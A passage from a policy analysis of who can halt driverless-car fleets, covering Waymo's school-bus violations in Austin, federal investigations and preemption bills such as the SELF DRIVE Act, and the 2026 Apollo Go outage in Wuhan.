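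The first event that Waymo later traced to this fault happened on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and on 5 November the company began installing a fix. The same day, it assured the district in writing that software updates were in place.

Five more violations followed that letter, and the district concluded that the updates were not working. But all 19 violations happened by 14 November, and Waymo did not finish installing the updates until 17 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software, which weakens the district's conclusion. Even so, the district had good reason to be alarmed, because it had just received Waymo's assurance.

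A further violation on 1 December was harder to explain this way, because every car had the update by then. There may also have been more than one fault. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it had found, but the district's transport director said some cars had not stopped for the buses at all.

### Waymo's answer, and what Texas could do

In its letter, the district demanded that Waymo stop all automated operation from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its vehicles would obey the law. The demand was not limited to areas near schools, although some news reports described it that way. A ban only near schools would have done little to protect children who board a bus near home.

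The transport director said that Waymo "disagreed". On 4 December the district told Reuters that the company was refusing to halt, Claims Journal reported. A day later Waymo announced a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company said its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not grant the district's request to suspend service.

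The district also tried to help Waymo fix the problem. In early December it lent the company seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the total was 24.

Local officials could still issue tickets. The fine is $300, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so ticketing all 24 violations would have cost the company $7,200. Fines like these can deter a person who pays them out of a salary, but they give a company almost no reason to park a fleet for a third of the day.

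The city itself had little more power. Its staff collect incident reports and pass them to the operators, according to the City of Austin's public information page, *Autonomous Vehicles*. Hoodline's *Robotaxis Stall in Austin Floodwaters* (2026) reports that staff have also asked companies to keep cars away from major incidents and to join emergency drills.

On 29 April 2026 a city council committee held a hearing on driverless cars and emergencies. During a mass shooting on 1 March, a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance for a few minutes until a police officer drove the car away. Officials said this had not significantly hindered the response. The committee invited Waymo, but the company did not attend, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026).

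Waymo said it had already given city and state officials a detailed, confidential account. One of its directors told Axios that such a forum was probably not the best way to discuss the details. Even if that is true, residents learn nothing from a confidential briefing and cannot check later whether the company kept its promises.

The state had no practical way to stop the fleet either. It could not enforce its authorisation requirement until the school year was ending, and even then Texas DMV would have had to give Waymo time to fix the fault first. No state order against Waymo over the school buses has become public.

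### Thirteen months of federal action

The federal government had the power to investigate and began doing so before the district made its demand. Media reports of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus prompted the first investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The table counts months from 22 September 2025, the date of the first event that Waymo traced to the fault.

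| Date | Action | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation | 0.8 |
| 17 November 2025 | Waymo finished installing its repair | 1.8 |
| 20 November 2025 | Austin ISD demanded a stop at school bus times | 1.9 |
| 24 November 2025 | NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped | 2.1 |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles | 2.6 |
| 23 January 2026 | The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation | 4.0 |
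| 28 May 2026 | Texas could begin enforcing its authorisation requirement | 8.2 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opened a query into whether the repair had worked | 13.5 |

None of these steps took a car off the road. The email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), came from the director of NHTSA's defects office, who could not require Waymo to stop. She asked whether the company had stopped operating at the times the district had named, or planned to, and whether it would file a recall.

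On 3 December NHTSA sent Waymo a formal list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo could lawfully refuse to stop its cars, but it had to answer the questions or risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

Waymo had decided on the recall the day before, eight days after Topka's email. Her questions may have hurried the decision, although the company had been analysing the risk since 30 October. The recall did not change how the cars drove, because every affected car had received the update more than three weeks before Waymo filed the report.

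The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. It opened its investigation after Austin ISD had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026).

One of those incidents, on 12 January, had a different cause from the fault that Waymo had repaired. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A software update that stops a car from setting off on its own does not prevent a remote worker's mistake like this one.

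Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. By the district's count, vehicles pass Austin's stopped school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, and Waymo's cars account for well under 1% of those passes. But Waymo's cars are also a small share of Austin's traffic. A fair comparison requires knowing how many times they met a stopped bus, a figure NHTSA requested in December 2025. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether its cars did better or worse than human drivers.

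On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether their recall repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed.

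NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so "most" is hard to interpret. If the agency counted all 19 of Austin's early violations, there must have been at least 20 later ones, many more than the five Austin had added by mid-January. But NHTSA's public summary lists only eight citations from Austin, so the agency may have counted differently.

*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reported Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citations since March. Both statements can be true if the later incidents fell mainly between November and March. Several months of term without a citation would be decent evidence of improvement in Austin, where every bus has cameras, but weaker evidence in a district without them. A lack of citations also does not prove a lack of incidents, since Waymo received no citation for the event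 of 22 September, which it found through its own monitoring.

The query began almost a year after Waymo finished the repair and nearly ten months after the district publicly reported that the violations were continuing.

### Cities that sought a say over permits

Austin ISD wanted to stop a service that was already running. Other cities have tried to get control earlier, when a company needs permission to start or expand.

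After the CPUC approved round-the-clock robotaxi service in August 2023, San Francisco asked the commission to reconsider. In December, after the DMV had suspended Cruise, the city asked a state appeals court to review Waymo's approval, but Waymo kept it. A win could have overturned the state's decision, but it would not have given the city the power to grant or withdraw permits itself. California courts give the commission considerable deference, and a company can normally keep operating while a case is pending.

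California's Senate Bill 915 would have given cities much more power, letting them run their own permit programmes for robotaxi services and limit fleet size and hours. Dave Cortese, a state senator from San José, proposed the bill, and the Senate passed it in 2024, but he withdrew it that July before an Assembly committee could vote. California's cities got emergency geofencing power that year instead.

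Boston has had some influence over testing. In 2017 it let nuTonomy, a start-up, test in one industrial park and then, in stages, on more streets, with a person in the driver's seat. When Waymo showed interest in Boston in 2025, some councillors proposed an ordinance that would require a human safety operator in every car and a city study before any service began. The council had not adopted it by the end of that year. Waymo needed a change in state law before it could run without a driver, so Boston did not yet need the ordinance to keep driverless taxis out.

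New York City issues its own testing permits. In August 2025 it allowed Waymo to test up to eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn, with a specialist at the wheel, and required the company to share data. The city also licenses taxis and other hired cars, which would give it some authority over a paid service. State law still required a driver. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited robotaxi services in the state outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan the next month for lack of support in the legislature.

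Washington, D.C., already had the power that San Francisco wanted, because its council passes the kind of laws that state legislatures pass elsewhere, although Congress can overturn them. The council has used that power mainly by not acting. Bills to allow driverless service have stalled, and companies can test their cars but cannot carry the public. No official has had to find that the cars are dangerous, and the companies have no order to challenge at a hearing.

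New York and Washington have had more control than San Francisco or Austin because no higher government had already authorised driverless service there. A city can get a say much more easily before the state legislature acts than after.

### Indirect tools

A city without a permit to suspend can still use its ordinary powers over streets, land and property.

| Tool | What a city can do | Main limit |
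|---|---|---|
| Kerb access | Ticket or tow badly parked cars, and decide where vehicles may pick people up | It does not cover how the cars drive |
| Depots | Use planning rules to control where a fleet charges and parks | The company can rent land in the next town |
| Airport contracts | Refuse entry to an airport it owns, or set conditions | The contract covers only airport property |
| Nuisance suits | Ask a court to stop noise or obstruction | A case can take months, and the judge decides |
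| Data requests | Ask for incident records, maps and emergency plans | The company can refuse unless a law or contract requires an answer |

Cities can issue many parking tickets to driverless cars without changing much. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, reported that San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with fines totalling $957,008. That is about $115 a ticket. Waymo received almost as many tickets in the first six and a half months of 2026 as in all of 2025, although a growing fleet may explain part of the rise. Popa (2026), in *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*, reported that Waymo's fines in Austin had reached only $9,325 by July 2026, and that 64 of the violations were in tow-away zones.

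A city has more control at an airport it owns than on its streets, because a driverless car company needs the owner's consent to operate there. San Francisco owns its international airport, which gave Waymo a permit in September 2025 that began with specialists at the wheel and moved towards paid rides in stages. The city had earlier asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to have driverless services expand in set stages on city streets, but did not succeed.

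Depots give a city some leverage over the whole fleet, since every car has to charge somewhere. In December 2025 Santa Monica, California, ordered Waymo to stop overnight work at two charging sites after neighbours complained about noise, including the beeping of reversing cars. Waymo sued the city, and the city brought a nuisance case against Waymo. A dispute like this can reduce noise, but it is a poor way to deal with dangerous driving, because a judge deciding whether a depot is too loud has no reason to consider how the cars behave around school buses.

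Cities also risk losing in court if they use an ordinary power as a disguised ban. Texas, for example, bars cities from regulating driverless cars. A parking rule that applies to every driver would probably survive a challenge under that law, but one written only for robotaxis might not.

### The argument over local control

Supporters of local control point out that city agencies often see a problem first. San Francisco's officials understood the Cruise dragging within a day, and Austin ISD had video of cars passing its buses. Opponents can reply that a city can report what it sees without the power to halt a fleet. Local officials also misread evidence, as Austin ISD may have done with the five violations in November.

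But reporting better evidence protects people only if the state has to respond to it. The CPUC dismissed San Francisco's records as anecdotes, and Texas does not have to consider a city's views in a suspension case.

Accountability is a second reason to give cities power. People in Austin face the risk from cars on their streets and can vote out their council, while most Texas voters have probably never encountered a robotaxi. However, voters are more likely to complain about a car that passes a stopped school bus than to credit the council for a crash that didn't happen, so local politicians may stop too many safe systems.

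The most common objection to city regulation is fragmentation. Los Angeles County has 88 cities, and a single taxi trip can cross several of them. Companies can program different rules for different places, as they already do with areas and speeds, so the technical problem is probably smaller than they suggest. The problem for passengers would be worse, because if one city banned night service and its neighbour did not, a car might have to drop someone at the boundary at 11 p.m. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that policymakers and transport experts had called Texas's 2017 ban on city regulation necessary for the industry to grow.

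Concern about jobs also affects local decisions. A rule that every robotaxi must carry a human operator may make the cars safer, but it also protects drivers from competition. Moving the decision to the state does not remove this pressure, as Hochul's withdrawn proposal suggests. An elected government can reasonably decide to protect taxi drivers, but it should say so, because a ban that officials present as a safety measure will be hard to lift even when the cars are safe.

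A local ban might also cause injuries. Suppose human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles and robotaxis have 85% fewer, as in the industry comparison. If human drivers cover the 10 million miles a year that a banned fleet would have driven, the city will have about 25 extra injury crashes a year. The real number would be lower if some passengers took a bus or stayed at home, and the 85% figure is uncertain.

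By the same calculation, stopping that fleet for eight hours on each of 20 school days would probably cause less than one extra injury crash. The safety argument against local control is therefore strong if a city can keep robotaxis out for years, but weak if it can only stop them at certain hours for a month.

Austin ISD asked for the second kind of halt, but with a condition that could have turned it into the first. In its letter, the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. No taxi company could promise that about its human drivers, and Waymo could not have promised it in January, when a remote worker gave a car the wrong answer. If the district could have enforced this request as written, the halt would probably have lasted at least until March and might never have ended.

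## When federal law would override a state's halt

Texas took away its cities' power over driverless cars with one clause in a statute, and Congress could do the same to the states. It has not done so yet, but members introduced bills in 2026 that might. The Safety Act of 1966, which governs federal vehicle standards, could already override some state orders.

### Express and implied preemption

The federal power to preempt state law comes from the US Constitution. Congress can write a preemption clause into a statute (*express preemption*). Courts can also infer preemption (*implied preemption*), usually because a company cannot obey both laws or because the state law would obstruct a federal goal. Less often, they infer it because federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room to add their own rules.

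The Safety Act's express clause requires state vehicle standards to be identical to federal ones on the same aspect of performance. The act also has a savings clause, which preserves some state law. Under that clause, complying with a federal standard does not exempt a company from liability at common law, the judge-made law under which injured people usually sue.

The Supreme Court worked out how these clauses fit together in two cases about restraints. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Alexis Geier, who had crashed a 1987 Honda Accord, argued that the car should have had an airbag. The federal standard for that year required automatic restraints, such as airbags, in only some of each manufacturer's cars. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the savings clause kept the lawsuit outside the express clause but did not protect it from implied preemption. The transport department had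 deliberately chosen to phase in a mix of devices, and a legal duty to install airbags would have obstructed that plan.

*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) looked similar but had the opposite result. Thanh Williamson died in a crash while wearing a lap belt in a minivan's rear aisle seat. Federal rules let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for that seat, and Mazda argued that the lawsuit would take away that choice. The Court allowed the suit because the department had left the choice open largely because of cost, and preserving it was not an important aim. In both cases the justices considered the government's view of the conflict, so a court would probably give some weight to NHTSA's opinion of a state order.

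A DMV order is more vulnerable to preemption than either lawsuit, because it isn't a common-law claim and the savings clause doesn't cover it. It is protected now because there is no federal standard for how well an automated driving system must drive. NHTSA's inaction doesn't by itself bar states from acting. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court let a state lawsuit over an unguarded boat propeller proceed, although the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided not to.

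That protection may not last. The Trump administration is developing safety requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). If NHTSA adopted a standard for detecting construction zones, the express preemption clause would apply to state standards on that subject, and Congress would not need to vote.

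### The car or its driver

Courts have not settled whether the express preemption clause would also cover the suspension of a driverless permit. A court could treat the suspension as a rule about vehicle performance, which federal law may displace, or as a decision about who may drive, which states control.

California would compare its order to taking away a driving licence. A state can revoke the licence of someone who keeps driving into closed lanes, even if their car meets every federal standard, without setting a standard for cars. NHTSA gave this argument some support in 2016, when it told Google, whose driverless-car project became Waymo, that it would treat the software as the "driver" when interpreting certain federal standards.

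Waymo could reply that the state has judged the car's equipment, and that the company can satisfy the state only by changing it. It might cite *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2004), which concerned rules requiring fleet operators around Los Angeles to buy cleaner vehicles. Federal law barred local emission "standards" for new vehicles, and the local regulators argued that a rule for buyers was not a standard for manufacturers. The Supreme Court rejected that distinction. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid federal preemption of a performance standard by applying it to whoever operates the car.

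A suspension over lapsed insurance clearly concerns the operator, while New Jersey's proposed demand for extra sensors clearly concerns the car. California's finding of an imminent hazard falls in between, because the DMV is keeping Waymo's cars off freeways until they can detect cones but did not tell Waymo how they must do it. The more precisely the DMV specifies what the technology must do before it lifts the order, the more its conditions will resemble a vehicle standard.

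### What the SELF DRIVE Act would require

Bob Latta, a Republican congressman from Ohio, introduced a bill in February 2026 that would settle part of this question. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) would require a manufacturer to develop a safety case before selling an automated driving system or introducing one into interstate commerce. The safety case would have to argue, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury.

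The safety case would cover the hardware and software, the operational design domain and the methods the company used to assess safety. It would also have to explain how the vehicle can respond to emergency vehicles and school buses, reach a minimal risk condition and obey state and local traffic laws. NHTSA's eventual rule would require a separate safety case for each version of the system. Under that rule, Waymo would have needed a new safety case for the software release that led its cars to pass school buses in Austin, though it might have written one without noticing the fault.

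The company would write a safety case and hand it over on request, but NHTSA would not have to approve it before the cars went into service. The bill gives NHTSA until 30 September 2027 to turn the requirement into a formal safety standard. If the agency missed the deadline, it would have to send Congress a report explaining why.

The bill would not let a federal agency order a fleet off the road immediately. Breaches of the new requirements would bring civil penalties. The nearest thing to a federal permit is a provision for test vehicles that Congress exempts from the usual safety standards. NHTSA could authorise limited commercial service with these vehicles and cap their number, mileage or time in service in each place. It would gain no such control over an ordinary robotaxi fleet. The bill would also require passenger vehicles built only for driverless use to let the people inside command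 a safe stop, but that command would stop only their own car.

A House subcommittee forwarded the bill to the full Energy and Commerce Committee by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her name and voted no, but predicted that Congress would eventually agree on a bipartisan law (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The committee had still not reached a bipartisan agreement by 17 June, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The committee's leaders hoped to attach the bill to a larger transport package. There is no public record of a later vote, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

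### What it would take from the states

Under the bill's preemption clause, states and cities could not prohibit a manufacturer, "in whole or in part", from making, selling, importing or introducing into interstate commerce any driving system for which it has developed a safety case. They also could not require manufacturers to report information about the crashes the bill covers, such as those that kill or hospitalize someone.

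States and cities would keep their authority over traffic laws, vehicle registration, safety and emissions inspections, congestion, insurance, environmental rules and general consumer protection. States could also enforce requirements identical to the federal ones, and injured people could still sue.

This list omits licensing. The 2017 SELF DRIVE Act would have preempted state laws on vehicle design, construction and performance while preserving traditional state powers, according to Jones Day's *SELF DRIVE Act Cruises from Committee to Full House* (2017). The bill expressly listed licensing among those powers. It passed the House by voice vote in September 2017 but stalled in the Senate, according to FreightWaves' *House committee urges Senate to advance self-driving vehicle legislation*. A company could argue that the sponsors of the 2026 bill omitted licensing on purpose.

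The ban on state crash reporting would also weaken halts, though less obviously. Companies would report crashes to a national database, which states could access, within 30 days of the crash or 10 days of learning of it, whichever is later. These deadlines would replace the current five-day limit for the most serious crashes. Under them, Cruise could have waited until 1 November 2023 to report its crash, eight days after the California DMV suspended the company. A court might also treat the DMV's demand for the video as a forbidden crash-reporting requirement. The DMV could still require reports of stalled cars and of entries into construction zones if no crash occurred.

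### The freeway restriction as a test case

If Congress had passed the bill, as introduced, before November 2026, and Waymo had developed a safety case, Waymo could have asked a federal court to strike down the DMV's freeway restriction.

California would argue that the clause protects making, selling or importing a vehicle, or introducing it into commerce, but not driving it on a freeway. The bill's drafters wrote about "commercial operations" elsewhere, so they could have protected operation here too. Waymo remained free to build cars and run them on surface streets. California could also call the restriction a traffic rule, since states have long decided which vehicles may use a freeway and commonly exclude bicycles.

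Waymo would rely on the phrase "in whole or in part". It does not sell its robotaxis, so it arguably introduces them into commerce only by operating them, and a freeway ban prohibits part of that operation. Unlike a ban on bicycles, which applies to every bicycle, the DMV's order names one company and depends on what its software did. Waymo could add that its safety case already has to show that the cars respond properly to objects and emergency vehicles, so the DMV would be reopening a judgement that Congress had left to manufacturers and NHTSA.

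California has the better argument if the freeway order is considered alone, because "introducing" is a strange word for driving a car that has been in service for months. But its permit requirement would be much harder to defend, since it forbids a company to deploy driverless cars until the state agrees. If a court struck down that requirement, the DMV would have no permit left to restrict, so the freeway order would be invalid too. California would then have to rely on a power the bill preserves, such as suspending the cars' registration or passing a traffic law that closes freeways to any driver, human or not, who repeatedly enters construction zones.

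A court might also uphold only part of the order. It could let the DMV keep the cars off freeways but bar the agency from demanding proof that they can detect construction zones, since that demand looks more like a performance requirement. The state could then impose a halt but would be unsure what evidence it could require before lifting one.

The bill protects a manufacturer only if its safety case meets the statutory description. California could try arguing that Waymo's did not, because Waymo's cars had repeatedly behaved in ways the company must have argued they would not. But the bill gives only NHTSA a right to request the safety case, so California might have to sue before it could read it.

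The bill's list of preserved powers limits only the bill's own preemption clause, not the older one in the Safety Act. Once NHTSA issued the safety-case rule as a federal standard, Waymo could argue that the standard covered every aspect of how its cars drive, leaving no room for a different state standard. California could reply that a duty to write a document does not set a level of performance. Even if the state eventually won, a judge could block the restriction while the case was pending, letting the cars return to areas where road crews were working.

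### Driverless trucks under BUILD America 250

The BUILD America 250 Act is a five-year, $580 billion transport bill with a section on driverless commercial vehicles in interstate commerce. It would give the transport department two years to write a national safety standard. The standard would require manufacturers to show through a safety case that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. A person would have to be aboard any driverless vehicle that carries mainly children or hazardous materials requiring warning placards.

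Jacobin's *Congress Is Trying to Preempt State Robotruck Regulations* (2026) described the bill as blocking states from setting safety standards for driverless trucks. Peters and colleagues, lawyers at Holland & Knight, read the same provision as clarifying that existing preemption of state truck-safety laws also covers driverless trucks. Much of the difference comes from the existing law, which does not erase every state rule but lets the transport secretary forbid a state to enforce one. The secretary can block a stricter state rule if it has no safety benefit, is incompatible with federal rules or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. In 2018 FMCSA, the federal truck regulator, used this power against California's meal and rest break rules for truck drivers, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision.

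California would therefore probably keep its power to suspend a driverless truck fleet at first, but a federal official could remove it. The consequences would be less serious than for robotaxis, because FMCSA can already stop a dangerous trucking company immediately.

Only a committee had passed the bill, by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May, despite the title of Peters and colleagues' article. The bill was still not law in mid-November. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee from January, has said he will not start from scratch, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026). Congress has until 11 December to extend the existing transport programmes, according to *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* (Obando, 2026). An extension would leave the truck provisions for the next Congress.

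The bill could still end up covering robotaxis. The Miami Herald reported that members of the Senate Commerce Committee have wanted to use the transport package to create a national framework for driverless passenger cars as well.

### One national rule, and when it should begin

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, argues that the lack of federal standards and a patchwork of state laws have slowed the adoption of driverless cars, according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz*. Jeff Farrah, who heads the industry's trade association, made a similar case in his Senate testimony, and his *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026) urged Congress to put a comprehensive federal framework into the transport bill. A state that keeps robotaxis out also denies blind residents a car they could use alone. The National Federation of the Blind, which has no fleet to run, called a national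 framework urgently needed in its *Letter to Senate Commerce, Science, and Technology Committee leaders* (2026).

The complaint about a patchwork of state rules has some merit even for halts. After California's November order, riders in other states lost their freeway trips. But Waymo chose to stop those trips, and that may have been sensible, since the cars share software.

Unions are among the opponents of the SELF DRIVE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Safety, State Involvement Should Be Central to AV Regulation, Says Trades* (2026) reported that two insurers' associations have asked for a continuing state role. Their request is harder to dismiss as an attempt to protect drivers' jobs, but insurers have their own interest in state control because states regulate insurance.

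The best argument against the bill is that a company would gain protection from state prohibitions as soon as it had developed a safety case, while NHTSA's detailed rule might not arrive until September 2027 or later. Supporters can answer that NHTSA would keep its recall power in the meantime, and that a company without a safety case would be breaking federal law. But NHTSA's recall power did not take any of Waymo's cars off the road in 13 months of school bus investigations.

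Cruz and Farrah's case for uniformity is also much stronger for some state powers than for others. It is impractical for a company to build a different car for each state, so one national design standard makes sense. But a company can keep its cars off freeways in one state by changing the software's settings. Congress could set the design standard and still add emergency suspensions to the list of powers states retain. Companies would fairly object that a hostile state might call any minor fault an emergency, but a prompt hearing can address that better than removing the power.

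### Proposals to override state AI laws generally

Other federal proposals in 2026 concerned AI as a whole. None would clearly stop a state from halting a robotaxi fleet.

| Proposal | Effect on a state's power to halt a deployed system | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | None directly, but the Justice Department could sue over a state's AI law | Signed in December 2025; cannot repeal state law |
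| White House legislative framework | None; it asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Recommendations only, from March |
| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | None directly; it argues that federal law can displace state AI laws that conflict with it | Proposed in July |
| Great American AI Act | Probably little, since it targets laws on AI development | Discussion draft from June |
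| FRONTIER Act | Little for robotaxis; it would limit new state duties on developers of the most advanced AI models | In a House committee since July, with a rewrite under way |

In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the federal government can pressure states in other ways. The December order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after the Justice Department and the AI company xAI had sued but before any court had ruled. A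 state could likewise weaken its own power to halt an AI system without having lost in court.

The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would override state laws related to AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace several state laws that impose duties on developers. Waymo both develops and operates its system, but a freeway ban concerns its operation. An order to retrain the software would come closer to regulating development. States would regain their power after three years, but that would do little to help a state facing a hazard in the first year.

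In July the same two members introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill was referred to committee on 23 July. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to be transparent about risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, but it would preserve state rules for those who deploy or use AI. A state could therefore still order a business to stop using a dangerous system, though the state might learn less about the danger beforehand.

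Unlike the SELF DRIVE Act, the FRONTIER Act would create a federal power to halt. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development or deployment of an advanced model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. The developer could seek a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. A developer that disobeyed the order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

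In November Trahan called for changing the bill to "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal law but keep those that protect people more. Democrats take control of the House in January, so that version has a better chance there than the original. Someone would still have to decide which state laws protect people more, and a company under a state halt could argue that its system is safe and that stopping it protects nobody.

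## How other countries divide the authority

Congress is still debating how to divide authority over driverless cars between Washington and the states. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom have national statutes on the question, while China combines ministries' pilot programmes with each city's own rules. In all four countries, national officials assess the vehicle and a more local body has some say in where it may operate. The countries differ more over who can stop a fleet already in operation, a problem Wuhan's officials faced in the spring of 2026.

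### The Wuhan outage

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan began calling the traffic police about driverless taxis that had stopped in the middle of the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. In their notice, the police attributed the stoppage to a system failure and did not say how many vehicles were involved, according to Liu and Chen's *Wuhan police rescue passengers stranded in robotaxis* (2026). A traffic police officer said there were at least 100, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A later commentary on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), estimated 80 to 100, many of them on the city's ring roads.

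Passengers' experiences depended on where their car stopped and whether anyone answered their calls. One waited ten minutes, pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds, then opened the door and left, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another said the system cut off every emergency call and it took more than 20 phone calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). On an elevated road, a passenger waited nearly two hours for the traffic police. The police said nobody was hurt, though 凤凰网 described several rear-end collisions in which drivers could not avoid the stopped cars.

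Neither Baidu nor the government had published a detailed cause by late July. The news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reported that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform and that each then entered a minimal risk condition, stopping where it was. This fits what the agent told the first passenger, that the network had failed, but no official has confirmed it. If the account is right, each car followed its safety design, and the danger came from so many cars stopping at once on fast roads. In San Francisco's blackout three months earlier, most of the waiting cars eventually drove on by themselves.

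### A halt in one city and a freeze on growth

Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that Apollo Go had stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan. The next day, the city's transport bureau said it was investigating the cause, was pressing the company to fix the problem and would publish its findings.

The Wuhan service stopped within about a day of the first calls, while California took 22 days to suspend Cruise in 2023 and six days to bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026. But who made the decision in Wuhan is unclear. The first confirmation came from the company, and no official order has become public. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said only that the service was suspended while local authorities investigated. The authorities may have ordered the suspension, or the company may have paused the service voluntarily and then not felt free to resume it.

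The national government responded differently. In April the industry, public security and transport ministries met officials from cities with driverless cars and called for local safety reviews. On 29 April Bloomberg reported that China had also stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles. The report, which The Star carried as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, cited unnamed sources who said companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start a test project or enter another city. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the ministries did not respond to its questions.

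Even if the report was accurate, the freeze did not halt cars already in service. Pony.ai said its robotaxis in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen were running normally, and WeRide said the same of its Chinese services. Pony.ai also said its preparations in two more cities were on schedule.

Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, contrasted the freeze with America's failure to keep robotaxis away from crime scenes, but a ban on new permits would not have kept existing cars away from those scenes. The 2023 suspension of Cruise is a closer match for what happened in Wuhan, because it took operating cars off the road.

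A freeze makes sense when the hazard grows with the fleet. If one lost connection can strand every car, a city is better off finding that out with 100 cars than with 1,000. But a freeze restricts every company, including those whose cars never stalled. The earlier freeze that Bloomberg described, in late 2024, followed protests in Wuhan by people who feared for taxi drivers' jobs. It lasted several months and had little to do with a fault. Without published reasons, outsiders have trouble telling a safety measure from an attempt to calm the public.

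### Whether the freeze ended

The freeze appears to have eased in July, about three months after Bloomberg reported it. The government never publicly announced its start or end.

| Date in 2026 | Apollo Go in Wuhan | New permits in China |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Baidu's customer service confirms the citywide stop | – |
| 29 April | Service still stopped | Bloomberg reports the freeze |
| Late June | Service still stopped | An industry-wide safety review ends, by Bloomberg's account |
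| July | Residents film cars on the road, some with safety drivers | Momenta announces a Shenzhen testing permit; Bloomberg reports a gradual resumption in some cities |
| 3 August | A news report says people can book rides in three districts | – |
| November | City officials describe road tests ahead of a phased commercial return | – |

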